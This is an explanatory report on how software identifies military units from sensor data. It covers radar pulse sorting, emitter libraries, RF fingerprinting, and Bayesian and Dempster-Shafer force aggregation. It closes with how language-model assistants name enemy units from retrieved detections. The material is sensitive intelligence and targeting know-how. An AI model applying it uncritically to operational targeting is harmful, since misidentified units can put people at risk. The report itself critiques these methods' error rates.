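The receiver makes a short record of each radar pulse, called a pulse descriptor word. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, give the five standard measurements:

| Measurement | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Carrier frequency | the radar's design and current setting |
| Pulse width (duration) | the radar's design and current task |
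| Time of arrival | when the radar transmitted, and its distance |
| Angle of arrival | where the radar is |
| Amplitude (strength) | the radar's power and distance, and where its beam points |

Software can measure more from a series of radar pulses than from a single one. The time from one pulse to the next is the pulse repetition interval. The pulses also grow stronger and weaker in a regular cycle as the antenna turns, and the length of that cycle is the scan period. A radio usually sends a longer signal, so the useful measurements are its frequency, bandwidth and modulation (the way the signal carries information).

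A radar can change its frequency between two pulses, but the vehicle carrying it barely moves in that time. The angle of arrival is therefore a dependable way to sort pulses by emitter, unless several emitters are close together, as in an air-defence battery.

### Separating the pulses

Pulses from all the radars in range arrive in one stream. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another, on almost the same frequency, sends one every 700. The receiver might record pulses at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000 microseconds, which looks irregular. The classical method takes the time difference between every pair of pulses and counts how often each difference occurs. Here 700 occurs four times and 1,000 three times. The only other difference that occurs more than twice is 1,400, which is two intervals of 700.

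This method works poorly when a radar deliberately varies the interval between its pulses, when the receiver misses pulses, or when many radars are transmitting. Agnihotri and Kaur tested it on simulated streams with an average of nine emitters in each window of 256 pulses. It scored 0.44 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. Their own neural network scored 0.58, but it sorted the pulses from those nine emitters into about 19 groups. On streams with five emitters, the network scored 0.83, or 0.75 when 30% of the pulses were missing.

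If the software splits one radar's pulses into two groups, the next stage may count two radars. A fielded system could merge many of the surplus groups by listening longer, so an operator would probably see fewer than 19. Nobody can check this publicly because real intercepts are classified.

### Looking up the type

Once the pulses are in groups, software compares each group with a library of known emitters. According to the patent *Emitter Identification through Unobserved Parameters*, a library entry can give the maker's origin, the model and optionally a serial number, and the system can attach a confidence score to the match. Here is an invented library with three entries and one measured signal:

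| | Frequency (GHz) | Pulse width (microseconds) | Interval (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal | 9.38 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Air-defence radar | 9.2–9.6 | 0.5–1.0 | 300–1,100 |
| Navigation radar | 9.3–9.5 | 0.1–1.2 | 500–2,000 |
| Artillery-locating radar | 9.0–9.5 | 5–20 | 200–500 |

The signal fits both the air-defence radar and the navigation radar. The scan period might distinguish them, but measuring the same three values more precisely would not, because the two radars' ranges for those values overlap.

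These three values can be enough to identify emitters when their settings differ sufficiently. *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Emitter Association using Channel Identification* (Talley, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier network that reportedly identified 58 emitters from these values with 98.7% accuracy.

In *Identification of Radar Emitter Type with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Apfeld, Charlish and Ascheid (2020) tested a much harder case, simulating three versions of one airborne radar that used mostly the same pulses but scheduled searching and tracking by different rules. Single pulses were not enough to tell the versions apart. A network that used the order of the dwells (the periods in which the beam stays on one spot) recognised one version fairly easily, but needed longer sequences, up to about three minutes of signal, to separate the other two. All of that signal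 has to come from the same radar, so mistakes in separating its pulses from other signals carry over into the identification.

Noise also limits identification. The signal-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, and at −20 dB it is a hundred times weaker. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested a classifier at ratios from −20 to 18 dB on two simulated datasets, each with five kinds of pulse. Its recall was 95.2% on one and 86.4% on the other. When it could decline to classify the fifth of the pulses it was least sure about, recall on the rest rose to 99.7% and 95.0%, although the classifier itself was no better. Knowing the kind of pulse also gives only one clue to the type of radar, because different radars can use the same kind.

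### Recognising one particular device

Specific emitter identification, or radio-frequency fingerprinting, is the attempt to recognise an individual device from its signal. Two radios from the same production line differ slightly in their oscillators, filters and amplifiers, and these differences slightly distort their signals. If analysts can recognise one radar each time it transmits, they can follow it from place to place. If they also know which battalion owns it, they can identify the battalion.

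The best public test on radar pulses uses 12 software-defined radios, whose signals are set largely by software, bought as a single batch. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded the radios' pulses in an echo-absorbing chamber. Their best network achieved a macro-F1 (the average of each device's F1 score) above 0.98 at 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on pulses that sweep through a range of frequencies. At 0 dB it was close to guessing.

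Using radios from one batch made the task harder, but other choices made it easier. The researchers set the radios' filters to exaggerate the differences between devices, and they used the test data to decide which version of the network to keep. They trained and tested the network on recordings from one receiver channel in one session. They also recorded the radios on a second day, after heating, and through three other channels, but have not yet published those results.

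Wi-Fi researchers have tested such changes. Singh, Dhanraj and Sheriff (2026), in *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting*, used WiSig, a public collection of Wi-Fi signals, and got these results with their main network:

| Test | Transmitters | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, same receivers | 28 | 99.1% | 3.6% |
| About a week later, same receivers | 6 | 93.7% | 16.7% |
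| Receivers not used in training | 10 | 52.9% | 10% |
| Large population | 150 | 61.6% | 0.7% |

A change of receiver did far more damage than a change of day, because every receiver adds distortions of its own. The later-day result may be flattering, though. It covers only six transmitters, and the network had trained on three earlier days with all 12 receivers. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained on one day's recordings did little better than guessing on the next day's. (A variant of their own network reached 79.7% with 150 transmitters, so that figure is not a ceiling.)

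Accuracy can still be well above chance when both the receiver and the day change. The method in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) was trained on signals from two receivers and was between 65% and 70% accurate on signals recorded by other receivers on three later days.

Some data from the new receiver helps a network identify devices. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a network adapted with a few samples identified known devices 81.5% of the time on the same day and 81.3% on another day. But with some pairs of receivers, it still accepted many unknown devices as known ones. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy at 24 dB in simulation,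 after the old and new receivers had both recorded the same transmitter. An army could make these recordings with its own transmitter before sending a new receiver to the front.

Hills, buildings and vehicles also change a signal on its way to the receiver by adding echoes. Talley and colleagues gave their networks only these effects of the path, and the networks still told four transmitters apart with 97.2% and 88.9% accuracy. A fingerprinting network could therefore learn to recognize echoes from the hillside behind a radar instead of the radar itself, much as an image network can identify a truck by the gravel next to it. The fingerprinting network would then become less accurate when the radar moved.

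### Which emitters point to a kind of unit

Even a perfect identification of an emitter may reveal little about the unit. A common tactical radio, for example, may be in nearly every vehicle of an army. The 1S91 radar reveals more. Each battery of the 2K12 Kub, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile system, normally has one 1S91 vehicle and about four launchers, so detecting a 1S91 is good evidence of a Kub battery.

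The likelihood ratio expresses the difference. Suppose that a receiver would report a 1S91 on 60% of days if a Kub battery were in the area, and on 1% of days if there were none, because the software sometimes mistakes another radar for it. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60. If the odds on a battery were 1 to 20 beforehand, they become:

1/20 × 60 = 3, or a probability of 75%

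Suppose the receiver would hear the radio on 90% of days from an armoured battalion and on 85% of days from a mechanised infantry battalion. The ratio of the two is 1.06, so hearing the radio raises the probability that the unit is an armoured battalion only from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 21%.

If false reports of a 1S91 occurred on 5% of days instead of 1%, the ratio would fall to 12 and the probability of a battery to 38%. Even a distinctive radar is weak evidence if the library's false-alarm rate is high, and armies do not normally publish that rate. *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (Casterline, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) recommends this kind of Bayesian method for weighing competing explanations of what an adversary is doing, but the method needs such rates as inputs.

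Exported equipment also weakens the inference. Russia and Ukraine both operate S-300 air-defence missiles, so an S-300 radar's signal may reveal the kind of unit but not which side it belongs to. The radar's location may reveal the side, as may its fingerprint if someone has recorded that particular radar before.

### Changed, unlisted and silent emitters

Casterline and colleagues point out that library matching works only if somebody has already observed the signal and recorded its characteristics. They add that collecting new signals was manageable until software-defined emitters arrived. A software-defined radar can change its frequency, pulse width and pulse interval with each pulse. White and colleagues note that this can defeat the usual ways of separating pulses by emitter, and that one software-defined device could imitate several radars at once. An operator might then mistake one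 emitter for several.

Public data on these radars is scarce. *RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) found that very few studies of radar signal classification use experimentally recorded signals, so most published scores come from simulations.

Armies also keep some settings, called war reserve modes, off the air in peacetime so that foreign receivers can't record them. At the start of a war, software may therefore fail to recognise a radar that its library has covered well for years. It should report an unknown emitter, but a basic classifier picks the nearest type on its list. *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning* (Charlish and Apfeld, 2021) compares six ways to recognise that a radar is not on the list. This is difficult partly because there is little or no labelled data on new transmitters, according to *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown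 Emitter Detectors* (2025). A report of "unknown" can still be useful, because an unfamiliar signal from a place where a known radar stood yesterday may be that radar in a reserve mode.

A crew can also switch its radar off. Howard, Shebert and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Selection in Cognitive Radar Networks*, treat the absence of a signal as one of an emitter's possible states, which is a sensible way to count silence as evidence. In the Kub example, the probability of a day without a report is 40% if the battery is there and 99% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so a silent day lowers the probability of a battery from about 5% to 2%. If the receiver would hear the crew on only 5% of days, the ratio is 0.96 and a silent day is almost no evidence that the battery is absent.

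### Matching an emitter to a vehicle

When a sensor detects a radar's signal and an image shows vehicles, software or an analyst has to decide which vehicle sent the signal. Howard and colleagues write that earlier studies combining radar tracks with signals assumed this pairing was known, which may not be true in practice. Nobody seems to have published a measured error rate for matching emitters to vehicles in images, but geometry gives an idea of how hard the matching is.

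An error of one degree in a signal's angle of arrival is an error of about 520 m at a distance of 30 km. Several receivers can narrow the position down by crossing their bearings. Reducing the position error by a factor of ten reduces the number of candidate vehicles by a factor of a hundred. In an area with ten vehicles per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 500 m contains about eight vehicles, while one with a radius of 50 m would contain another vehicle by chance less than one time in ten.

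The error grows with the delay between the signal and the satellite image. If the satellite passes ten minutes after the signal and the radar has driven off at 30 km/h, the radar may be 5 km away, and the vehicle nearest the signal's position in the image is the wrong one. A command post may also put its antennas some distance from its vehicles, so there can be no vehicles even at the exact position of the signal.

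Software can narrow the choice by considering only vehicles that could carry the radar, which works if the image labels are right. But in tests on radar images, Shaya found that a network often labels a rare vehicle as a common one, and a radar carrier is usually rare. If the network has labelled the carrier a truck, the filter excludes the correct vehicle and may match the signal to another one nearby. The signal may also be matched to the wrong vehicle if the image detector missed the carrier.

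If the software can't match a signal to the vehicle that sent it, it may count that vehicle twice, once as a radar and once as a truck. It is often better to record the radar as somewhere inside the circle the signal could have come from, and wait for a second bearing or a sharper image, than to attach it to the nearest vehicle. The next step will treat that vehicle's label as a fact about the unit.

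## From a group of vehicles to a named unit

Detectors and receivers give a decision-support system a list of vehicles and emitters, with positions, times and probable types. Turning that list into units is called force aggregation. In *Evidential Force Aggregation*, a 2003 paper from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Johan Schubert defines it as two processes. Clustering groups objects that seem to belong together, and classification compares each group with templates to decide what kind of unit it is. The program then treats each unit as a single object and repeats both processes one echelon higher, so that vehicles are grouped into platoons, platoons into companies, and companies into battalions.

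Vehicle labels are often wrong when the terrain or the viewing angle is new, and detectors miss some vehicles and report others that aren't there. A useful method has to work on groups that contain all three kinds of error.

### From sightings to vehicles

*Conflict-based Force Aggregation* (Cantwell, Schubert and Walter, 2001) tests the lowest levels of the process on a simulated battle. A red company advances across hills and forest towards a small town defended by a blue company, in an area of about 10 by 10 km. Each company has 17 vehicles. The vehicles sight each other 356 times in 13 minutes. Each sighting records a position, time, direction of travel and vehicle type, which at long range can be as vague as "tracked vehicle".

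The program first has to work out how many vehicles caused these sightings. It gives every pair of sightings three conflict scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a single vehicle cannot have caused both:

- Speed. The program calculates how fast a vehicle would have had to drive to be in both places. Above 25 metres a second (90 km/h) the conflict is 1, and below 22 it is at most 0.01.
- Type. "Tank" and "tracked vehicle" do not conflict, because a tank is a tracked vehicle. "Tank" and "personnel carrier" have a conflict of 1.
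- Direction. Vehicles can turn, so a difference in direction counts only if it is at least 45 degrees and the sightings are no more than 8 seconds apart.

The scores combine like this:

overall conflict = 1 − (1 − speed conflict) × (1 − type conflict) × (1 − direction conflict)

A single score of 1 therefore rules out the pair. The program looks for the grouping with the least conflict within groups. It starts with almost random groups and lets sightings move freely between them, then makes moves gradually harder until the groups settle. More groups always mean less conflict, so the program adds groups only until the remaining conflict falls below a threshold.

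### From vehicles to platoons

Two vehicles in the same platoon should be close together and heading the same way. The program takes the median distance between them while both were in view. Up to 300 m there is almost no conflict, and at 1,000 m the conflict is complete. Two vehicles 650 m apart have a distance conflict of about 0.5. If their directions differ by 45 degrees, their direction conflict is 0.25, and the same formula gives a combined conflict of 1 − 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.63.

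To form platoons, the program starts with single vehicles and builds candidate groups by adding one vehicle at a time. It drops groups that are too spread out or match no template. The template for a tank platoon has five tanks, and the one for a mechanised platoon has four tracked personnel carriers. A group with four of the five tanks has a template conflict of 0.2. The program combines this with the average conflict between pairs of vehicles in the group.

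Many candidates contain the same vehicles, but a tank cannot belong to two platoons at once. The program therefore searches for a set of candidates that accounts for every vehicle, uses none twice, and has the least conflict overall. Suppose there are eight tanks in an evenly spaced column, so that the spacing favours no particular split. The templates alone give these scores:

| Split | Template conflict of each platoon | Conflict of the whole set |
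|---|---|---|
| Five tanks and three | 0 and 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Four tanks and four | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.36 |

The program would report two platoons that are each one tank short. A full platoon followed by one that has lost two tanks scores almost as well, and the difference of 0.04 is too small to justify preferring either grouping. Cantwell and colleagues found that such near-ties are "more or less the normal state of affairs". They admit that presenting one grouping as the truth is more or less arbitrary, but they think the program must take that risk because its users rarely have time to study the alternatives.

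The simulated battle ended like this:

| | In the company | In view | Counted by the program | Platoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 17 | 14 | 10 | one mechanised, one anti-tank, two carriers left over |
| Red | 17 | 8 | 9 | one tank, one mechanised |

The program treated at least one red vehicle as two. Only eight red vehicles were in view, but it filled nine places, with four tanks and an unspecified tracked vehicle in the tank template's five places and four carriers in the mechanised template. The extra vehicle filled a place that should have been empty, which made the result look perfect.

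Clustering by pairs is fast, but no single pair shows how many tanks are in the whole group. Six tanks can all be close to each other even though no platoon has six. *Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering* (Schubert, also 2001) adds a correction. The program first keeps only the sightings that clearly belong to a group and picks a template for them, then reassigns the doubtful sightings to groups whose templates still have room. This should reduce the number of misplaced vehicles. However, it also lets an early guess about the unit influence which vehicles are assigned to it, so a vehicle that would have counted against the guess may end up in another group.

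The same paper has a rule for groups that match no template exactly. If a group has five vehicles and the templates have four and six, the program ranks the template with six higher, because 5/6 is more than 4/5. Schubert's reason is that a group with one vehicle too many still contains the complete unit, while a group with one too few does not. But that argument seems to favour the template with four, because five vehicles can contain a complete unit of four but not one of six. The rule also makes units look larger than they are in a radar image full of false detections.

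### Levitt's Bayesian version

Tod Levitt had applied probability to the problem in the 1980s. *Model-Based Probabilistic Situation Inference in Hierarchical Hypothesis Spaces* (Levitt, 1985) describes military evidence as a hierarchy from raw sensor data up through the levels of an army. *Bayesian Inference for Radar Imagery Based Surveillance* (Levitt, 1986) deals with how certain a system should be about the situations it infers from radar images. *Utility-Based Control for Computer Vision* (Levitt, Binford and colleagues, 2013) shows step by step how such a system works. That paper went online in 2013, but the newest works it cites are from 1988.

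The method arranges units in two hierarchies. The part-of hierarchy records what each unit consists of: companies are part of a battalion, and battalions are part of a brigade. The is-a hierarchy records kinds: an armoured battalion is a battalion, and so is an artillery battalion. If an image is too coarse to tell them apart, the program can settle for "battalion" and still use it as evidence for a brigade. (The published example uses an invented army from Mordor, with steam engines and catapults.)

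For each place where there may be a unit, the program keeps a list of explanations that exclude each other and cover every case, such as armoured battalion, artillery battalion and no military unit. Their probabilities add up to 100%. Bayes' rule, written here in probabilities instead of odds, links one echelon to the next:

probability of a brigade after the finding = probability of the finding if there is a brigade × prior probability of a brigade ÷ overall probability of the finding

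Here the finding is a probable battalion and whatever the program has learned by examining it. Engineers have to specify beforehand how common brigades are and how they appear in the sensor data, and the method gives a correct answer only if these inputs are accurate.

The posterior probability at one echelon then becomes evidence at the next. Suppose a cluster has a 70% probability of being a tank company. If it is one, there is an armoured battalion around it 80% of the time, and if it isn't, 10% of the time. The probability of the battalion is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. A program that passed on only the label "tank company" would give 80%, because it would ignore the 30% chance that the cluster isn't a tank company.

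The program also uses its estimate for a larger unit to revise its estimates for the smaller units within it. Once a brigade is likely, the program raises the probability that a weak cluster is a battalion if the template places another battalion there. This helps it find units that the sensor barely picked up, but if the brigade is a mistake, it also makes stray detections look like battalions.

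### Terrain, formation and independence

The US Army built an experimental system partly on this work. *Imagery Exploitation System / Balanced Technology Initiative* (Esch, 1992) describes how the system, IES/BTI, searched radar images for units of company size and above. It discarded detections on ground that vehicles could not cross and clustered the rest. It then calculated a likelihood ratio for each cluster by comparing features such as the number of vehicles, width, length and density with those of true and false units. It also calculated a ratio for each single detection, which was at least 10 for 90% of the military vehicles and 1 or less for half of the false alarms.

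Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the type of unit is fixed. Suppose the odds that a unit is an armoured battalion are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratios are 3 for its formation and 4 for the terrain. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 12, the odds become 3 to 1, and the probability is 75%. But a column may be long and thin because it is following a road, in which case formation and terrain are partly the same evidence. If the true combined ratio is 5, the probability is only 56%.

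IES/BTI attached each piece of evidence at a single echelon and let the network carry its effect to the others, as Esch explained in a second paper with the same title (Esch (1992), in *Imagery Exploitation System/Balanced Technology Initiative*). This kept the program from counting the same vehicles once for the company and again for the battalion. It did not prevent double counting when two kinds of evidence at the same echelon had a common cause.

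When explanations need the same vehicles, the belief in them can't add up to more than 100%. In the Mordor example, the program ended with two possible brigades that overlapped. It reported a 99% belief that there was a brigade and placed it at the position of the likelier one. The 99% applied only to whether a brigade was in the area, not to its position or members. IES/BTI drew overlapping outlines when two explanations were about equally likely and left the choice to the analyst.

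Even a careful calculation cannot make the match exact. According to Esch, more than half of the detections in a radar image may be false, because the engineers chose to find over 90% of the real vehicles however many false alarms resulted. Missing vehicles also make a formation harder to recognize, and real units often depart from the formations in the manuals.

### Buying evidence only where it helps

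A hundred vehicles can form about 75 million groups of five. Levitt and colleagues avoided checking most of these groups by starting from clusters of about company size. Ten such clusters can form only 120 groups of three. Their program could then refine a cluster's type, check the terrain under it, compare its formation in detail, or use a high-resolution sensor, which is accurate but normally expensive.

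To choose among these actions, the program estimates how much each would change the probabilities one echelon up:

value of an action = sum over the larger units of (expected change in probability, up or down × importance of that unit)

In an example from the paper, the user wants to know whether there is a task force, so a task force has an importance of 0.8, while a catapult battalion and "anything else" have 0.1 each. Suppose examining the vehicles would raise the probability of a task force by 30 points and lower the other two by 20 and 10. The value of examining them is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.27. An action that moved 30 points from "anything else" to the catapult battalion would have a value of only 0.06. The program picks the actions with the highest total value that fit into the available processing time.

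In the Mordor example, the program first refined the types of four clusters, a step with a value of 11,522 and a cost of 1,600. In the second round, it classified one cluster at high resolution, with a value of 619 and a cost of 1,320. It then combined the companies into larger units, combined those into two rival brigades, and finally checked the terrain under both.

This saves time, but the result depends on the request. A program searching for a task force does little to distinguish other units, so an operator should trust its reports about them less. IES/BTI also stopped once it had enough evidence to answer the request, so it could leave evidence against that answer unexamined.

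### Schubert's reports with two possibilities

Cantwell and colleagues objected to the Bayesian approach for two reasons. The probability of detecting a vehicle is hard to know because it varies with the sensor, the weather and the terrain. Bayes' rule also compares explanations of the same data, but each way of dividing the vehicles into units produces different groups to explain. They used a measure of fit instead, and conceded that it ignored how common each type of unit is and how likely the sensor was to miss a vehicle.

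The developers of IES/BTI considered the theory behind the Swedish method but chose Bayes instead. According to Esch, they did so partly because small errors in the probabilities did little harm and engineers could readjust them for a new theatre of war. Without readjustment, a system might keep using probabilities suited to an earlier war.

That theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, is attractive because it can handle reports that are only partly specific. An observer may be sure that there are two armoured vehicles without knowing whether they are tanks or personnel carriers. Dempster-Shafer theory can give a weight to "tank or carrier" without dividing it between the two. Any weight that supports nothing in particular goes to "no information", and the weights in each report add up to 1.

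Schubert works through an example with two reports about different vehicles in the same group. Report A gives a weight of 0.5 to two tanks, 0.3 to two vehicles that are tanks or carriers, and 0.2 to no information. Report B gives 0.6 to one or two vehicles that are tanks or carriers, and 0.4 to no information. The example has two templates, one with four tanks and one with three carriers.

The program multiplies the weights for every combination of the two reports, then compares each combination with each template in two ways. The first compares each vehicle type separately and keeps the worst match, and the second compares only the total number of vehicles. The fitness is the average of the two scores. In the first row below, two of the four tanks are definite, which gives 2/4. The total could be four, which gives 1, so the average is 0.75. For the carriers, none of the three is definite,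 which gives 0, but the total could be three, which gives 1, so the average is 0.5.

| Report A | Report B | Weight | Fitness, four tanks | Fitness, three carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two tanks | one or two of either | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| two tanks | no information | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| two of either | one or two of either | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| two of either | no information | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
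| no information | one or two of either | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| no information | no information | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The tank template wins by 0.625 to 0.5, and the program classifies the group as the unit with four tanks.

These scores are not probabilities, since they add up to 1.125 although only one of the templates can be right. As the last combination shows, two reports with no information would give both templates 0.5, because the number of vehicles might be right. The carriers' template therefore gets the same score it would get with no information. That score stays the same even in the first two rows, where two of the vehicles are tanks and a unit of three carriers is impossible.

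The lead comes entirely from the weight on "two tanks" in report A and equals a quarter of that weight. If the observer had given "two tanks" a weight of only 0.1 and moved the rest to "tank or carrier", the lead would shrink from 0.125 to 0.025, but the program would return the same answer. An operator who saw only the name of the winning unit could not tell the two cases apart. The size of the score would not help either. In the 2001 paper on reclustering, Schubert called a similar score of 5/8, also 0.625, "a high fit".

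Schubert calculates a separate number to pass on to the next echelon. The combinations with two definite tanks rule out the carrier template, so their weight of 0.5 goes entirely to the tank template. The other combinations neither rule out nor favour either template, so Schubert splits their 0.5 equally. The tank template gets 0.75 in total and the carrier template gets 0.25.

This number behaves more like a probability, but it depends on the assumption that one of the listed templates is correct. If the army also has a mixed unit of two tanks and two carriers, and somebody adds a template for it, the same rules reduce the tank template's share from 0.75 to 0.47 and give the mixed unit 0.37, although the reports are the same. The tank template's fitness stays at 0.625. Splitting the undecided weight equally also amounts to assuming that the units are equally common, so the method still depends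 on an unstated prior.

### A test on real forces

Schubert's two reports and the Mordor brigade are toy examples, and Cantwell and colleagues used a single simulated battle. IES/BTI had a harder test. Engineers tuned it on 18 images and then ran it on 33 images of other places that, according to Esch, contained "actual enemy forces". He does not say where these places were. Analysts with access to all sources of intelligence had marked the units they believed were there.

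| Unit | Number marked by analysts | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 63 | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| Battalion | 74 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Brigade | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

There is a public test of unit-level performance on real forces, but it did not measure whether the system named the units correctly. A unit counted as found if the system's results covered at least half of its vehicles, even if the label was wrong, and the system could find a brigade by finding its parts. The system often gave no type. In the one display that Esch shows, an artillery battery has a type, but two battalions and a company do not.

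Of the 87 battalions the system reported, 11 (13%) contained no real vehicles, as did 31 of the 138 companies (22%). The true error rate was probably higher, because the test did not count a "battalion" with one real vehicle and twenty false ones as an error. These results show only that the precision for battalions was at most 87%.

The analysts' marks are not certain either. They marked only vehicles they could see in the radar image, so a company completely hidden under trees could not count as a miss. The results measure how well the system agreed with well-informed analysts, which is useful but easier to achieve than agreement with the enemy's own records. The goal was 90% correctness in under five minutes for an area of 10 by 10 nautical miles. The system reached 61% for battalions, well short of that goal, although this was only the first of three planned rounds of testing.

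In the June 1992 paper, Esch rated how useful each kind of evidence had been in two theatres:

| Evidence | Europe | South West Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection | low | high |
| Terrain | high | low |
| Clustering into companies and battalions | medium | high |
| Combining units into larger ones | high | medium |
| Evaluating units against models | high | medium |
| Identifying the type of unit | medium | low |

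Almost everything changed between the theatres, so a system's settings and test results from one war may not apply in the next. Identifying the type was never rated high. The developers had found formations disappointing in both places. In Europe, units on the move or halted near a road did not keep to the classical shapes, while in South West Asia all units tended to have similar patterns or none. Artillery was an exception, because the physics of firing favours regular patterns. Programs that recognise single vehicles might have helped, but in 1992 they were too slow and could rarely distinguish all the types on a real battlefield.

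The Army later tested the system on images of Iraqi forces from Desert Storm in 1991. Expert analysts who used the system as a first pass performed 260% better on average, according to Levitt, Winter and colleagues (1995) in *Bayesian inference-based fusion of radar imagery, military forces and tactical terrain models*. The abstract does not define performance. A gain that large seems more likely to be in speed or the amount of imagery covered than in accuracy, since an analyst who was already right more than 28% of the time could not become 260% more accurate. The figure measures how well analysts performed with the software, not how well the software identified units on its own.

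### Newer sensors and learned templates

Current vehicle recognition is much better than it was in 1992, so the Army's percentages are a poor guide to what a modern system would score. The problem of combining evidence has changed less. *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (Nausner and Hubner, 2026) deals with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats rather than military units, but its calculation has the same form as Levitt's. Some of its sensors identify a type of object, and others only detect that something is there. An online map supplies the context, much as terrain does for a unit, because some threats are more common at a road junction than on grassland.

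In simulation, with three types and seven sensors, the method identified the right type 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote among the sensors. In a more realistic setting with four types and six sensors, only one of which could identify a type, the method was right 77% of the time and the majority vote 68%. Combining the probabilities before deciding was clearly better than combining the sensors' separate decisions.

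Nausner and Hubner also gave the program wrong assumptions on purpose. Moderate errors had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the program was badly wrong about both how common each type was and how well the sensors detected it, but much less when it was wrong about only one of these. If this holds for military units, a good order of battle could partly make up for a poorly understood sensor, and a well-understood sensor for a poor order of battle. The study cannot show whether it does hold. Nausner and Hubner warn that simulations "cannot establish meaningful real-world performance" and that the calculation assumes the sensors' errors are independent, which may not be true.

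A neural network could also learn what units look like from examples, without an analyst writing templates. A graph network would be a suitable design. It represents each vehicle as a point, and the line between two points records their distance and direction. The network passes information along the lines and then labels the whole group. In principle it could learn that a battalion's shape depends on the road, whereas Levitt's method has to treat the road as independent evidence or add a special rule for it.

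Training such a network would require thousands of groups of vehicles whose unit is known. A simulator can easily produce them, but its units deploy as its programmers expect. Images from exercises show an army's own troops, usually at full strength and on a few training grounds. A graph network could learn to recognize the roads of one training area, just as Shaya's image networks learned to recognize the ground around a truck. Only a test on different forces in a different place would show whether it had.

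## When a language model names the unit

A language model can name a battalion without stored templates or thousands of labelled units to train on. Its training text includes field manuals, military histories and news reports, so it can describe a tank battalion before it receives any detections. An engineer only has to supply the detections and let the operator ask which unit they indicate. This is much less work than building a matching program, but it is harder to find out why the model gave its answer.

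### From the question to the answer

When an operator asks which enemy units are in the region, as in Palantir's demonstration, an assistant would typically handle the question like this:

1. Search. The software turns the question into a database query, such as all detections within 50 km in the last 24 hours. It also searches documents. It has already split them into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.
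2. Assemble. The software puts the results into the model's input, along with the question and some standing instructions. A detection may arrive as a line of text ("tank, 14:05, north field") or as a structured object with separate fields for type, time, position and score.
3. Write. The model produces the answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the input and on what the model has already written. It may first call a tool, such as a program that counts objects or measures distances. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the input.
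4. Show. The operator sees the answer, ideally with links to the records behind it.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use an order of battle updated the same day, long after the model's training ended.

Maven has several tools that use language models, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. Maven Threads analyses files that users upload, Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM 40H AI Engineer* (2026), an unofficial draft manual for US Army Europe and Africa, covers how to feed database records into a model and check its output. As a further safeguard, a model's results enter the database as "proposals" for operators to review and approve, according to Palantir's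 *Platform overview*.

### What the answer leaves out

An engineer who doubts a result from Levitt's matching program can read and change its priors and its list of explanations, but a language model has no such list to inspect. If the model favours armoured battalions, that may be because they are common in the region or in the books it was trained on, and nobody can look up which. The answer "likely an armoured battalion" also doesn't show which other units, if any, the model evaluated.

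The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but that probability partly reflects the choice of wording. The probability of "armoured" would drop if the model often wrote "tank battalion" instead of "armoured battalion", although the two mean the same thing here.

An operator can ask the model for its reasons, and it will supply some, but even good reasons may not be what produced the answer. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested something similar for counting, where it can be measured, in *Give the Model a Finger*. They asked nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to put a numbered tag on each object in a picture and then state a total. The total matched the number of tags 90% of the time for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37% for Grok 4.5. For the last two, the total often can't have been based on the tags alone. A model's reasons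 for calling a unit an armoured battalion are harder to check, because there is no number to compare them with.

Template programs also have hidden assumptions, such as Schubert's equal split of the undecided weight, but an engineer can find that one by reading the rules.

### Errors between the records and the answer

Software that turns detections into text can drop the detector's scores. Suppose a detector labels ten vehicles as tanks, each with a well-calibrated score of 60%. About six of them are tanks. If the software passes on only "10 tanks", the language model receives what looks like a full Soviet-pattern tank company. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are tanks is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

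The search can also leave out detections. If it returns at most 50 and there are 400 in the area, the model describes only an eighth of the force, and readers can't tell this from the answer unless the software reports how many detections it left out.

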